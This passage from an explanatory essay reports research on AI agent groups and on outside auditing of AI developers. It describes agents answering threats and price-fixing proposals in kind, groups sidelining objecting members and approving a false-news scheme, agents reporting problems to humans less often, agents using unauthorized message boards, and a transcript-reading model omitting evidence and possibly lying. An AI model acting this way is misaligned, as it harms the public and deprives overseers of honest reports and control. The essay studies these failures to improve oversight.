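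Some evidence from other settings suggests that bad behaviour spreads. MINT Research describes an experiment in which AI agents ran competing vending businesses and emailed each other. When an agent received a threat, a falsehood or a proposal to fix prices, the odds of an equally bad reply rose by a factor of 1.65. Those agents were rivals, so the figure may not apply to a team.

Groups can also behave worse without any member proposing to break a rule. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for a business plan and were based on cases in which American regulators had punished a company for harming the public. The other two asked for software, including a program to choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening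 reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups came closer to the business goals on average than single agents did, but followed Anthropic's published standards of conduct for its models less closely. An AI judge rated the conduct in the plans from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earned top marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each plan also preferred the single agents' conduct.

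The main cause seems to have been the division of labour, which creates much the same trouble in human organizations. An agent that had to write the whole plan considered whom it might hurt, but one that only had to calculate the profits did not. When some agents did object, the others tended to leave them out of later emails. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's scheme for promoting false news stories even though its own design was more balanced.

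When Shen and colleagues switched to Opus 4.5, a better-behaved model, the gap in conduct between single agents and groups almost disappeared on the business plans and the sepsis task. On a news recommendation task, both improved by the same amount, so the gap did not narrow. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. One already behaved poorly alone, and another was bad at following the instructions for working in a group. Testing Opus 4.5 alone would not have shown which tasks its groups would handle well.

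Training agents in groups may change behaviour other than refusals. Avalon-M1-Mini's agents, for example, became less likely to report problems to humans, which a test that measured only refusals would have missed.

Shen and colleagues found these effects in groups of 3 to 16 agents, and varying how the groups were organized made little difference. A small test can therefore reveal some of the ways a group behaves worse than its members. Small tests are much less useful for detecting behaviour that one agent in a thousand starts.

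### Who could do the assessing?

The developer is best placed to run these tests because it has the model, the chips and the records, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report a standard set of figures to both government and independent auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI makes, the pace of progress, and how spending is divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Companies would also have to report incidents involving internal systems and explain how they decide to expand internal use. Existing laws either don't cover internal use properly or don't say what to report.

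Figures alone may not be enough, so Chan and colleagues also suggest having outsiders evaluate systems before a company uses them internally, or placing auditors inside companies. Other industries have precedents for this. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and bank regulators supervise large banks closely. Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules should apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or pass some threshold of ability.

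In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which began a month before that commitment, is probably the closest thing to embedded evaluation that has produced a public report. But that project had an end date, while an embedded evaluator would be there when the company decided to go from a thousand agents to ten thousand.

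The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to log cases of misbehaviour and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI agreed the terms of METR's investigation the day after METR published that proposal, according to MINT Research. This arrangement was voluntary and came after the harm had happened, so it shows what outsiders can do with access but doesn't give them access to the next collective before it is deployed.

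One objection to outside assessment is that it takes a lot of time and money. METR already needs one to two weeks for an ordinary measurement of a single agent, partly because people check suspicious runs by hand. Over six days at OpenAI, its investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI services to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. That is a modest amount compared with a run that costs millions, but few independent organizations could afford it often.

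Even with that spending, the investigators' analysis of the transcripts was unreliable. They used GPT‑5.6 Sol, which left out evidence, made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The same model had taken part in the incident, so another developer's model might have been a better choice. Whichever model is used, people can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so assessing a large collective will depend on how far they can trust AI to read it for them.

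Companies also object that outsiders would learn their secrets. This is a fair concern, and Anthropic raised it when it redacted METR's report. Companies could reduce this risk by reporting to governments and auditors instead of the public, but everyone else would then have to take the auditors' word, as readers of METR's report already do.

The most basic difficulty is that outsiders depend on what the developer shows them. In the data OpenAI first provided, investigators could link only about a quarter of the messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. Several main findings became clear only on their last visit, after OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more transcripts. The agreement covered mainly the week of 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. It also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's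 safeguards worked.

Outside researchers may be unable to test the most capable models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what it would do on advanced AI research. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means independent tests of automated research tend to use weaker systems than the laboratory itself uses.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues that companies shouldn't get to decide whether to grant this access. A legal right to records and models would address much of the complaint that assessors depend on companies, and assessors could then ask for runs that a company would rather not show. Chan and colleagues support stronger oversight but warn that governments could abuse it. Badly written rules might let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.
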